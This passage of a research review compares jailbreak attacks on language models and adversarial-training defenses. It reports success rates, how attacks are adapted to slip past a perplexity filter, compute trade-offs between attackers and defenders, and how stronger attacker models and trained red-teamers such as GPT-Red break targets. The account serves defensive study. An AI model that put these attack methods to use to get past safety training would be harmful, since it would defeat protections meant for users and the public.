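The worst-case account predicts that optimized strings will clearly outperform unusual natural prompts with equal compute, while the distribution-shift account predicts little difference. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that fluent prompts did better in every comparison. In the cases where the gradient-based attack reached 50% success, it needed 1.3 to 10 times as much compute as rewriting prompts. The comparison by Wang and colleagues also favors fluent prompts.

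*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* reports nearly the opposite. The study ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests, counted the FLOPs, and required every prompt to pass a fluency filter. The filter estimates how likely each token is to follow the one before, using counts from a trillion tokens of text. It then computes the perplexity of each run of eight tokens, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. A prompt fails if any run's perplexity exceeds 38,276, a limit that passes 99.9% of ordinary text.

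The filter stops almost all of the usual optimized strings. The researchers therefore adapted every attack to search only among prompts that pass.

| Attack | What it changes | Success without filter | Success when adapted to filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | A string inside a hand-written template | 89% | 82% |
| Gradient-based search | A string after the request | 28% | 24% |
| Genetic algorithm | Fluent text before the request | 22% | 19% |
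| Rewriting | The whole request | 13% | 13% |
| Beam search | Fluent text after the request | 10% | 10% |

Random search tries token changes and keeps those that make the unwanted answer more likely. It had the highest success rate by a wide margin, and also the highest for a given amount of compute. Making an optimized string look more natural lowered the success rate by only seven percentage points on average, so the string doesn't have to be gibberish to work.

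But the winning attack starts from a template that a person wrote, so it isn't purely a search, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the 82% the template would have achieved alone. Gradient-based search, which had no template, beat rewriting on nine of the ten models, but its average lead was only 11 points.

#### Why the studies disagree

Compute budget is probably one reason. On Llama 2 7B, the unfiltered random search typically used 3.4 × 10^16 FLOPs per request, nearly 20 times the compute of the ten gradient steps that Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed on a model of that size. Fluent prompts may work better when compute is scarce, and search may work better when there is more of it.

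The studies also disagree about how well the fluent attacks work. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* reports a success rate of 3% or 4% for the rewriting attack on Llama-3.1-8B. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.5% for the same attack on the same model. The two studies used different judges, rewriting models and budgets, and the first also gave every target a standing instruction to behave safely. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

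The judge's verdicts are especially doubtful here, because a rewritten request can drift from the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues showed their judge the rewritten prompt rather than the original request. In one of their examples of success, a request about pirating files without being caught had become one about sharing open-source software, and the judge still marked the answer unsafe. The N-gram study scored answers against the original request, which probably explains some of rewriting's poor results in that study.

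#### Equal access instead of equal compute

An attacker on a commercial service may worry less about FLOPs than about the number of calls to the model, because developers limit usage and suspend accounts that look abusive. He et al. therefore compared 11 attacks by the number of calls they made to the target model, with up to 100 calls per request on five models.

Among the simple methods, one set of eight fixed templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests, and random variation on 81.3%. Six of the seven automated attacks in the study that improve or recombine prompts did worse than random variation. The rewriting attack averaged 60.8%.

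Here too, the better attack depended on the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that explores a tree of rewritten prompts had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for random variation. After 100 calls, random variation had the higher rate, 96.0% compared with 91.5%.

The exception among the automated attacks succeeded on 98.7% of requests with an average of 3.9 calls to the target. It calls its own attacking model many times before it contacts the target, so its lead would shrink if compute were measured in FLOPs. Since most of that work happens before the target replies, its success is also weak evidence that an attacker needs feedback to find a model's weak points.

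Attacks that rely on feedback can be much less effective against some models. One such attack, which chooses its next strategy from the target's replies, succeeded on about 90% of requests to the two Llama models but only 38.5% and 16.0% on two open models from OpenAI. He and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI models word their refusals so uniformly that the replies give the attack little information. The best set of fixed templates, which needs no feedback, succeeded on 89.5% and 83.5% of requests to the same two OpenAI models.

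### When the search is too weak

Most of these comparisons appear to favor the distribution-shift account, because disguises that take little compute and ignore the model's replies often do as well as attacks that learn from those replies. But there are several reasons to think the searches that failed to beat these disguises were weak.

Ten steps is very few for gradient-based search. Ehghaghi and colleagues start from a string of 20 placeholder tokens and replace one per step, so at least half of the string is unchanged when the attack stops. The low success rates against Qwen3-4B and the fine-tuned Tulu 3 may mostly reflect an unfinished search.

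The search may also work less well on larger models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that gradient-based attacks succeeded less often as model size increased, and linked this to a more irregular optimization problem, in which small improvements are less likely to lead to a good solution. The study covers three models from three different developers, so size isn't the only difference between them. If this explanation is right, large models appear more robust to these attacks partly because the optimizer fails, and a better optimizer could remove that part of their apparent robustness. Jailbreak research has no equivalent of the standard set of strong attacks that gives image classifier research a reliable baseline.

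Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, where the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The same strings worked on Qwen3-8B for 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and further optimization soon stopped helping. We would expect such weak transfer if most of the strings exploit quirks of a single network, as the worst-case account holds. But the small model is so easy to attack that the search may never have had to produce a strong string.

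Wang and colleagues describe rewriting a prompt as optimization carried out in ordinary language. When they started prompt-based and gradient-based attacks from the same state, the prompt-based updates improved the prompt more effectively. Fluent prompting may therefore work better partly because a language model optimizes text better than a gradient does. The strength of a rewriting attack depends on the model doing the rewriting. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, an earlier version of the study by Panfilov and colleagues, found across more than 500 attacker-target pairs that more capable models are better attackers. The rewriting attacks that lost to templates and random variation mostly used a 7-billion-parameter model, so their results too may underestimate what an attacker can gain from a model's replies.

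## Does more safety training bring more robustness, and against which attacks?

Adversarial training makes a model much more resistant to the kinds of attack it was trained on. It often helps against similar attacks too, but it helps less the more an attack differs from those used in training. Most of the evidence concerns adversarial training because researchers can count the attacks and measure the compute that go into it. The amount of ordinary safety training is harder to measure. The Tulu 3 results suggest that later stages of ordinary safety training can make a model easier to jailbreak.

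### One round at a time

Howe and colleagues started from the classifiers described earlier, which had already learned their tasks from 20,000 unattacked examples. They adversarially trained Pythia models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion. Each round had three steps:

1. Attack examples from the training set, using the current version of the model, and add 200 attacked examples to a pool.
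2. Draw 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest from the unattacked set.
3. Train the model on these examples with their correct labels, and save a copy for testing.

The pool keeps growing, so the model trains on old attacks as well as new ones. The first round uses 200 attacked examples and 800 unattacked ones. By the fourth round, the proportions are reversed. After that, the selection favors recent attacks and attacks the model still gets wrong.

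The attacks also became stronger during training. The gradient-based search ran for 8 steps at the start and 64 at the end, because an attack of fixed strength would soon have produced few mistakes to train on.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The test attack ran for 128 steps, twice as many as the strongest attack used in training. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unattacked examples usually stayed the same or improved.

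Even a little adversarial training made Pythia models more robust. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of a model's pretraining compute succeeded about 50% of the time before adversarial training, and less than 10% of the time after adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute.

### Fewer examples but more compute

Larger models needed fewer training rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more FLOPs, because the compute for each round grows with the number of parameters. For example, a model ten times the size that needed half as many rounds would use five times the compute.

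The largest Pythia classifier has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so to use the same compute it would have to train for about 1/1,500 as many rounds. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds, which would leave the largest with less than one. It therefore can't offset its higher compute per round by learning faster.

Larger models may need fewer safety training examples mostly because they start out more robust. Within each family, models of different sizes improved at similar rates, and larger models that started ahead kept their lead but didn't extend it. This weakens the suggestion that safety training has a greater effect on larger models because they learn more from each example.

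Most of the compute in adversarial training probably goes to finding attacks. Running 200 eight-step attacks, testing 128 candidate strings at each step, takes about 70 times as many FLOPs as training on 1,000 examples by the usual rule of thumb, although reusing computation for the unchanged part of the text lowers that figure. Finding attacks with less compute could make adversarial training much more efficient, and Howe and colleagues note that methods for doing so exist.

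### Slow gains on images

Researchers studied adversarial training in image classifiers before they studied it in language models, and the returns were discouraging. In the standard test, which let the attacker slightly change every pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph, accuracy under attack rose from 44% for the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues to 71% for the best model of 2023.

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied how much of this progress more compute could produce. They trained 320 models with different sizes, training attacks and amounts of data, then fitted a power law to the best accuracy at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.01, so ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02. That would raise a model from 60% to a little over 61%.

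On that curve, raising accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much compute. The exponent is given to only one significant digit, so the true multiple could be a hundred times higher or lower. Small details of training mattered more than a tenfold increase in compute. When Debenedetti and colleagues repeated a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, they got 59.92%.

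Training on additional computer-generated images, however, gave much better returns. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, extended this approach with formulas that predict robustness from model size and the number and quality of training images. The formulas showed that earlier models were too large for their training data. With a better balance, a model a third of the size scored one percentage point higher than the previous record for the same compute.

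Their best model reached 73.71%, using more than 10^21 FLOPs. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs, roughly a billion times as much. That much computation would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

The formulas also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, partly because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Three members of the team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong and classed 727 as invalid for this reason. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy was 79.49%. The limit on pixel changes was supposed to prevent this problem, but it often failed when the attacked model was robust.

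These figures aren't comparable to the success rates below 5% on text, although they look much worse. Search works much better on images than on text, so the low rates for the text classifiers may be partly due to a weak attacker.

Larger models that read both images and text have since shown bigger gains. McDonald and colleagues compared three related models on questions about attacked images. The model with no adversarial training answered none correctly. A second, whose image encoder had received light adversarial training, answered 23% correctly, and a third, trained on attacked images throughout, answered 61%. The third model was also trained against pixel changes four times as large as the second's, so the two differed in more than the amount of training.

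### Moving the attack

Developers usually don't know which attacks their models will face. Howe and colleagues therefore trained models against one attack, then ran other attacks on the trained models. These tests are directly relevant to the two accounts of jailbreaks because they separate changes in the kind of input from changes in the strength of the search.

The easiest test replaced the gradient-based attack with the weaker search that builds a string token by token. Models of every size were also robust to this search, in proportion to how well they resisted the original attack. The search added 25 tokens, while the models had trained on strings of 10, so their robustness also extended to somewhat longer strings.

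Howe and colleagues found that training Pythia models on strings of random tokens protected them poorly against gradient-based search. The attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models and by less for larger ones. They suspect that small models benefit from learning something simple, such as ignoring odd text at the end of the input, while larger models have already learned this and need harder examples.

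The worst-case account explains this result well. Random and optimized strings had the same length and position, so training had covered this general kind of input, but the models were still vulnerable to strings found by a better search. The distribution-shift account can also explain the result if optimized strings count as a different kind of input from random ones. This reading is hard to rule out, but it makes the account less useful, since almost any successful attack would then count as a shift.

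Howe and colleagues also moved the gradient-based attack's tokens from the end of the prompt, where they had been during training, to 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of the robustness they had gained from training. Small models improved more slowly as training continued, and some stopped improving.

The model size needed for protection to transfer depended on the task. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, protection transferred on the spam task but not on the harder task of judging which conversation was more harmless.

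No model of any size reliably resisted the attack text when it was moved to the front of the prompt. Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed, so the result is less certain. Attacks at the front take much more compute because the model must reprocess everything that follows each change.

The pattern fits the distribution-shift explanation, because protection weakened as the attack text moved away from its position in training, even though the search method stayed the same. Text at the front could be a stronger attack because it affects how the model processes the rest of the prompt, but that wouldn't explain why large models were more robust than small ones when the attack text moved only a short distance.

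The worst-case account is consistent with these failures, but it doesn't explain why protection would fade gradually or why it would extend further in larger models. Size seems to help a model apply what it learned to slightly unfamiliar attacks, even if it doesn't help the model learn faster from familiar ones.

### Longer attacks from shorter ones

Attacks can differ from the training examples in length as well as position. Longer strings give an attacker more options, but developers need more compute to find them. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on short strings is enough to protect against much longer ones.

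Their theory concerns a greatly simplified language model with one layer, which learns to predict numbers from examples in its prompt. An attacker alters M_test examples at the end of the prompt, and the developer has trained the model with M_train altered examples. Fu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's error in which the part that depends on these lengths is proportional to

M_test² / M_train⁴ = (√M_test / M_train)⁴.

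This stays constant if M_train grows in proportion to the square root of M_test. If an attacker quadruples the length of the attack, say from 30 tokens to 120, a developer can match that by doubling the length used in training, from 10 to 20.

Fu and colleagues trained five open chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against gradient-based attacks that used strings of 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked the models with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. Training with 20-token strings reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% at every attack length. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token strings.

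Attack success correlated with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. This supports the practical advice more than the square root, because any rule in which attacks do better with longer strings and worse against models trained on longer strings would probably produce a positive correlation.

The relationship was also less consistent for attacks the models hadn't trained on. Against two other string-search attacks, it was statistically significant for only some of the models. Two more attacks almost never succeeded after training, which left little variation to explain.

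Training on short strings also helped a lot against an attack that rewrites the request instead of adding a string, but training on 50-token strings did no better than training on 5-token ones. Against Vicuna, the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 84% to 53% after training with 5-token strings and to 42% with 20-token strings, but it was 55% with 50-token strings. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 71% to 20% with 5-token strings and was 26% with 50-token strings. Developers who want more protection against rewriting probably have to train on something else.

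### Training on more kinds of attack

*MixAT* (2025) compares versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, trained against different attacks. One was trained on optimized strings and another on persuasive rewordings of harmful requests.

A third combined rewordings with attacks on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. The developer shifts these numbers in whatever direction makes a harmful answer more likely. The shifted numbers usually don't correspond to any real text, but finding them takes far less compute than finding actual tokens.

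The table gives attack success rates. The "any attack" column is the share of requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeds. The last column is the score on XSTest, which tests whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, so higher is better.

| Attacks used in training | Optimized strings | Persuasive rewordings | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
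| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Optimized strings | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Persuasive rewordings | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewordings and embedding shifts | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| All three | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on one kind of attack almost eliminated that attack but left the model vulnerable to others. For each of the two versions trained this way, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests. Training on both rewordings and embedding shifts lowered this to 15%. Adding optimized strings halved that rate but took eight times as much computation. The success rates move in steps of 2.5 points, so this last improvement probably amounts to three requests out of 40.

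The last column complicates the comparison. The version trained on optimized strings refused most of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and a model that refuses almost everything will resist many attacks without having learned to recognize them. The classification tests don't have this problem because refusing isn't an option.

#### A new attack on the broadest defense

Hu and colleagues later tested a version of Llama 3 8B that had trained on all three kinds of attack. They generated prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it the opening of a harmful answer, and it filled in a prompt that would naturally come before that opening. These prompts succeeded on 77% of requests, compared with 4% for optimized strings.

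Their proposed defense trains on such prompts. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best, and trained the model on them with embedding shifts added. They also tested each half of the method separately. In this table, "any attack" covers five attacks. The XSTest scores aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Optimized strings | Best-of-N | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack | XSTest score |
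|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Embedding shifts only | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Both | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Embedding shifts protected the model against attacks that search around familiar requests, but did little against naturally worded prompts outside its training data. Diffusion-written prompts covered more of that natural language but left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N. This is some of the best evidence that the distribution-shift and worst-case accounts describe separate weaknesses, and that fixing one doesn't fix the other.

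The overall improvement, from 88% to 36%, is less impressive than it looks because the defense trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the attack that had broken the other defenses. On attacks that neither model had trained on, it did about as well as the model trained with embedding shifts alone. Training on diffusion-written prompts alone did help somewhat against other kinds of attack, roughly halving the success of optimized strings and of the rewriting attack.

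More varied training prompts brought more protection. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of prompts per behavior from 1 to 16, the success of diffusion-written attacks fell from 54% to 22%, with little change in how often the model answered harmless requests. (The model in the table had a slightly higher XSTest score and a success rate of 32%.)

The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. After training on the 16 least effective prompts per behavior, attacks still succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single effective prompt. Adding many odd prompts to the training data won't reliably protect a model, because training on prompts that already fail against it does little to make it more robust.

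Effective diffusion-written prompts also exposed weaknesses that models share. Hu and colleagues tested attacks found on Llama 3 8B against five other models, two of which had special defenses. The diffusion-written prompts transferred far more often than optimized strings or Best-of-N variations. This matches their prediction that prompts revealing gaps in coverage would work across models.

#### Attackers that keep changing

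A defense that looks strong against existing attacks may fail against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that stronger attacks tailored to each defense could bypass published defenses against jailbreaks and similar attacks.

One response is to change the training attacks as the model improves. In self-play, developers train an attacking model and a defending model together, so that each adapts to the other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a single model in both roles. The attacks remained diverse with self-play, but converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, when only the attacker learned.

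*GPT-Red* (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale by training an attacker against several different defending models. The defender starts from a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Defenders improved fastest and became most robust when their attackers were also learning. Using several defenders made the attacks more diverse, presumably because an attack that exploits one model's quirks often fails on the others.

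Self-play is a more promising use of defense compute than repeating the same attack for longer, because it can both improve the search for weak inputs and widen the range of inputs covered. But a trained attacker finds only the kinds of attack its training rewards, so a person or a different search method could still find others.

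## Who gains when attackers and defenders both grow stronger?

Attackers gain when both sides double the compute they spend on a model of a given size, at least in the classification experiments that measured this. Moving to a larger model reduces the attacker's advantage and might eventually give the defender the advantage. If both sides instead improve equally in general ability, attack success should stay roughly the same, because it seems to depend on how far ahead the attacker is.

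### The price of a 2% success rate

Howe and colleagues measured the offense-defense balance by fixing the success rate and working out what it costs. For the copy of each classifier saved after every round of adversarial training, they estimated how much compute per input the gradient-based attack needed to succeed on 2% of the test inputs, and plotted this against the compute that adversarial training had used so far. With both axes logarithmic, a straight trend line for one model size has the form

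A = c × D^s,

where A is the attack compute per input, D is the defense compute, s is the slope and c sets the height of the line.

If the slope were 1, doubling the defense compute would double the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia model. With a slope of 0.7, for example, doubling the defense compute multiplies the compute the attacker needs by 2^0.7, or about 1.62. An attacker who also doubles their compute then has about 23% more than they need, and their success rate rises above 2%. To double the compute the attacker needs, the developer has to use about 2.7 times as much compute for defense.

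The attacker's compute surplus compounds with each doubling. After ten doublings on each side, the attacker has 1,024 times the original compute but needs only 2^7, or 128, times the original to hold the success rate at 2%, so it has eight times as much as it needs.

The surplus does more damage when success rises more steeply with attack compute. Howe and colleagues model the log-odds of success as a linear function of the log of attack compute, so multiplying compute by some factor multiplies the odds of success by that factor raised to a power. If the power is 1, an eightfold surplus raises the success rate from 2% to about 14%. If the power is 0.5, the rate rises to about 5%. With a power below 1, the surplus still helps the attacker, but the success rate can rise slowly.

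The 2% mark is also hard to measure precisely. The test sets had 500 inputs, so 2% is about ten successful attacks, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%.

A subtler problem is that the attack runs only in whole steps. Howe and colleagues estimate when success reaches 2% by interpolating linearly between the rates before and after the step that crosses it. Against a weakly defended model, the first step may cross it. If that step broke 40% of inputs, the estimate would be a twentieth of a step, which no attacker can run. This would understate the compute an attacker needs at the left end of the graph and make the line look steeper than it is. Correcting for this would probably make the balance look worse for the developer.

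### Larger models sit on higher lines

The attacker has the advantage on every line, but Howe and colleagues suggest that developers could win in the long run, because the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left. This means that for the same defense compute, the attacker needs more compute against a larger model.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the balance. Suppose both sides measure compute as a share of the model's pretraining compute, and a model ten times the size doubles c. A developer who moves to the larger model and uses the same share for adversarial training uses ten times as many FLOPs. The attacker now needs twice the share, which is 20 times as many FLOPs. The compute the attacker needs therefore grows faster than the developer's from one model to the next, with an effective slope of about 1.3, even though the slope for each model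 on its own is still 0.7.

The comparison needs to use shares of pretraining compute, because in raw FLOPs the lines would shift in the developer's favor even if larger models were no more robust. Suppose one model is ten times the size of another, but both need the same number of training rounds and attack steps. The larger model then takes ten times as much compute both to defend and to attack. On a graph in FLOPs, this moves its line up and to the right by equal amounts, which puts it above the smaller model's line because the slope is less than 1. With a slope of 0.7 and equal defense compute, the larger model would appear to take about twice as much compute to attack. Dividing by pretraining compute removes this effect for the Pythia models, which share the same training data.

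The correction is rougher for Qwen2.5 because Alibaba has not published how many tokens each model was trained on. Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the rest. Expressing attack compute as a share of pretraining compute would also be misleading for families in which larger models are trained on much more text. Pretraining compute then grows faster than the compute per attack step, so the same attack is a smaller share for larger models.

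#### How far the forecast stretches

The forecast depends on c continuing to rise. Howe and colleagues say that if the trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. They also conclude that adversarial training becomes more effective as models grow. That is hard to reconcile with their own training curves, in which larger models started out more robust and only kept that advantage. If the initial advantage explains the trend, the forecast requires larger models to keep starting out more robust, and without safety training they don't do so reliably.

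Spam is an awkward task to base this conclusion on, because larger Pythia models were not reliably more robust on it before adversarial training. A clear ordering by size appeared only after that training, and even then the Qwen2.5 sizes were harder to tell apart.

The largest models also supply the fewest data points, because Howe and colleagues ran only five rounds of adversarial training on them to keep total compute similar across sizes. The trend line most relevant to forecasts about very large models therefore rests on about five checkpoints of a model with 11.6 billion parameters. It would be surprising if the trend stopped at that size, but that is not much data to extrapolate from.

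Better defenses could change the outcome sooner than larger models do. Howe and colleagues note that more efficient ways of finding attacks to train on might change the slopes in the developer's favor. Reducing training compute by a constant factor would help even without changing the slope. At a slope of 0.7, a developer who can do the same training with a tenth of the compute can do ten times as much training with the original amount, which raises the compute an attacker needs fivefold. Developers can also filter inputs and outputs, but this study did not measure how the compute an attacker needs grows when several defenses work together.

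### Who pays, and how often

The two axes count compute differently. A developer runs adversarial training once per model, but an attacker uses more compute for every request, so Howe and colleagues divide the total attack compute by the number of inputs attacked.

Pretraining the 11.6-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOPs. Adversarial training with 0.001% of that compute takes 2.1 × 10^17 FLOPs. An attack with 0.0001% takes 2.1 × 10^16 FLOPs per input, so attacking ten inputs takes as much compute as the entire defense. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who doesn't care which input works has to attack about 50 inputs, on average, for one success.

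This makes "more expensive than defense" an odd threshold. Reaching it would mean that attacking a single input takes as much compute as all of the adversarial training. For a public service under constant attack, the attackers' combined compute would exceed the developer's long before that.

But an attacker who wants one dangerous answer doesn't care how much compute the developer used. In the Pythia example, an attack that used as much compute as the whole defense would still take less than ten minutes on one leading AI chip. A model is protected when attacking it costs a lot compared with what the answer is worth, and neither the slope nor the finish line measures that.

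Attackers can also spread their compute over many attacks. Howe and colleagues optimize a separate string for every input, which makes the attack strong but prevents reuse. A prompt that works on many requests needs to be found only once, and an attacking model can be reused once it is trained. OpenAI trained the attacker described in *GPT-Red* with about as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and designed it to work against models and settings that were not part of its training. OpenAI's aim was to improve its own defenses, but a hostile group with the same resources could spread the training compute over every model it attacked.

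Progress in attack methods helps both sides, because most of the compute in adversarial training probably goes into finding attacks. A new method that finds the same strings with a tenth of the compute would reduce the compute attackers need tenfold if only they had it. If the developer had it too, the same amount of compute would allow nearly ten times as much training, and at a slope of 0.7 the compute attackers need would only fall by about half. On these assumptions, publishing a better attack does much less harm than keeping it secret among attackers, provided developers retrain their models with it. Models whose weights are already public can't benefit, because nobody can make their users update.

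### A familiar attack is the developer's best case

In the main comparison, attackers used the method the developer had trained against. The slope was even worse for the developer when Howe and colleagues moved the optimized string to a different place in the input, or replaced the gradient-based search with the weaker one that builds a string token by token.

Both accounts of jailbreaks lead us to expect poor returns from more training against the familiar attack, so the slope for that attack doesn't help us choose between them. Under the worst-case account, training moves the inputs that the model fails on further away, but an efficient search needs only a little more compute to reach them, as in the noise example for images. Under the distribution-shift account, extra rounds against the same attack add little that the model hasn't already seen.

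The change in slope is more informative. Like the earlier transfer tests, it favors the distribution-shift account, because the developer was using compute to cover one kind of input and the attacker had switched to another. Each further unit of defense compute also gave less protection against the token-by-token search, and a cleverer attacker can't be the reason, because that search was weaker than the one used in training.

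### When the attacker is the more capable model

Attackers now commonly use a language model to write their prompts, and both the attacking model and the target improve from year to year. Panfilov and colleagues tested how the pairing of attacker and target affects an attack's success. They ran 22 attacking models against 29 targets, over 600 pairs in all, using four attacks that imitate human red-teamers by using ordinary language. They first "unlocked" the attacking models, removing the safety behavior that would have made them refuse to write attacks. They counted an attack as successful if any of 25 attempts worked.

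More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply as targets overtook them. To put a number on this, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's benchmark score) − logit(target's benchmark score).

The benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The logit here uses natural logarithms instead of base-10 ones. The predicted success rate is then

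success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k × gap + b))),

and the median fit has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table works this out for five gaps, and shows what each would mean if the target scored 80% on the benchmark.

| Gap | Attacker's score against a target at 80% | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 97% | 94% |
| +1 | 92% | 72% |
| 0 | 80% | 31% |
| −1 | 60% | 7% |
| −2 | 35% | 1% |

Each one-unit increase in an attacker's capability lead over its target multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. An attacker as capable as its target succeeds on less than a third of requests. To succeed on half, an attacker needs a lead of about 0.46 units.

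Attack success declines gradually as the target catches up with the attacker and passes it, with no sudden drop at the point where they are equal. In percentage points, success falls faster while the attacker is still ahead, from 72% to 31%, than it does afterward, from 31% to 7%. Even an attacker one unit behind the target still succeeds on about 7% of requests.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so if attacker and target both gain one unit, attack success doesn't change. In the compute experiments, by contrast, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. The two results don't conflict, because a doubling of compute and a unit of benchmark logit are unrelated quantities, and what a developer spends on capability isn't aimed at robustness.

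The result matters for deployed models, whose scores stay fixed while attackers move on to newer tools. If an attacking model goes from one unit below a fixed target's score to one unit above it, predicted success rises from 7% to 72%. Panfilov and colleagues accordingly warn that more capable open models raise the risk to existing systems. A developer may therefore need to retest an old model whenever a much stronger open model appears.

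#### More attempts can make up for less ability

The predictions apply to 25 attempts, and the low success rates would rise if the attacker made more. At a gap of −1, the predicted rate is 7% of requests. If every request were equally hard and each attempt independent, 250 attempts would raise it to about 54%. If requests varied in difficulty and success followed the Best-of-N power law with an exponent of 0.3, 250 attempts would raise it to about 27%. Neither assumption fits these attacks exactly, but both estimates suggest that ten times as many attempts could make up for much of a one-unit gap, so a weaker attacker who makes many attempts may be about as dangerous as an evenly matched one who makes few.

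### Models that don't fit the curve

Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of their comparison of targets. These models show that a developer can make a modestly capable model robust, which the capability gap can't account for.

The formula can represent safety training as a lower b. If safety training cut an evenly matched attacker's success from 31% to 5%, the attacker would need a lead of about 1.25 units to get back to 31%. Against a target that scores 80%, the attacker would have to score about 93%. By this estimate, strong safety training protects the target as much as a sizable increase in its general ability would, and developers can use it without waiting for the next model.

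Data from a single target show how much a better attacker helps, but not whether the target's own ability protects it. The target's ability and its safety training both raise or lower the whole attack-success curve, so one curve can't separate their effects. Separating them requires comparing targets, but the more capable targets are probably also newer, and their developers have had more time to work on safety. Some of the fall in attack success against more capable targets may therefore come from safety training that happened to improve alongside benchmark scores.

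So the effect of attacker capability is much better supported than the effect of target capability. The formula would predict that weaker attackers mostly fail against a very capable model with minimal safety training, but I doubt many security researchers would rely on that prediction.

### Will human attackers fall behind?

Based on the gap, Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers should become less and less effective, because models improve while human ability stays about the same. Human red-teamers may eventually be unable to jailbreak new models.

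Suppose a skilled human attacker is equivalent to a model that scores 90% on the benchmark. The median fit predicts an attack success rate of 31% against a target that also scores 90%, 8% against a target at 96%, and 2% against one at 98%. Between the last two targets, a difference of only two points cuts the predicted rate by more than two-thirds. At that end of the scale, a few benchmark questions with wrong answer keys could change the forecast as much as a real difference in ability.

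The forecast also relies on the less certain part of the relationship. It assumes that the attacker's capability stays fixed while the target's grows, so it is right only if greater capability by itself makes a target harder to jailbreak. But people can attack with the help of strong open models, which improve every year, so their capability as attackers grows even if their own skill doesn't.

Most importantly, an exam score is a poor measure of skill at persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, which hints that understanding people matters more to an attacker than general knowledge. Scores in different subjects tend to rise together, so the correlation can't establish this. A person with years of practice at jailbreaking chatbots may be a far better attacker than their exam score would suggest. Exam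 scores can be just as misleading about how well a target resists attack, as they were for the early Llama models.

*GPT-Red* compares human and machine attackers more directly. It mainly covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks a model by planting instructions in text the model reads, so the results may not carry over to requests for harmful information. On scenarios from a public competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them. The specially trained attacker succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans or GPT-5.5.

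This supports half of the forecast. Models are overtaking people as attackers, at least on this task. It doesn't show that people are running out of successful attacks. To find out, researchers would need to measure whether experts take longer to break each new generation of deployed systems.

The same experiments also weaken the case for predicting attacking skill from general ability. With an equal number of tests on the target, the trained attacker beat GPT-5.5 and tended to make more use of its tests. Practice at attacking evidently improves this skill a lot. The attacker found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5. Developers who rely on public models' benchmark scores may therefore underestimate what attackers can do, because those scores leave out what a determined group could add by training.

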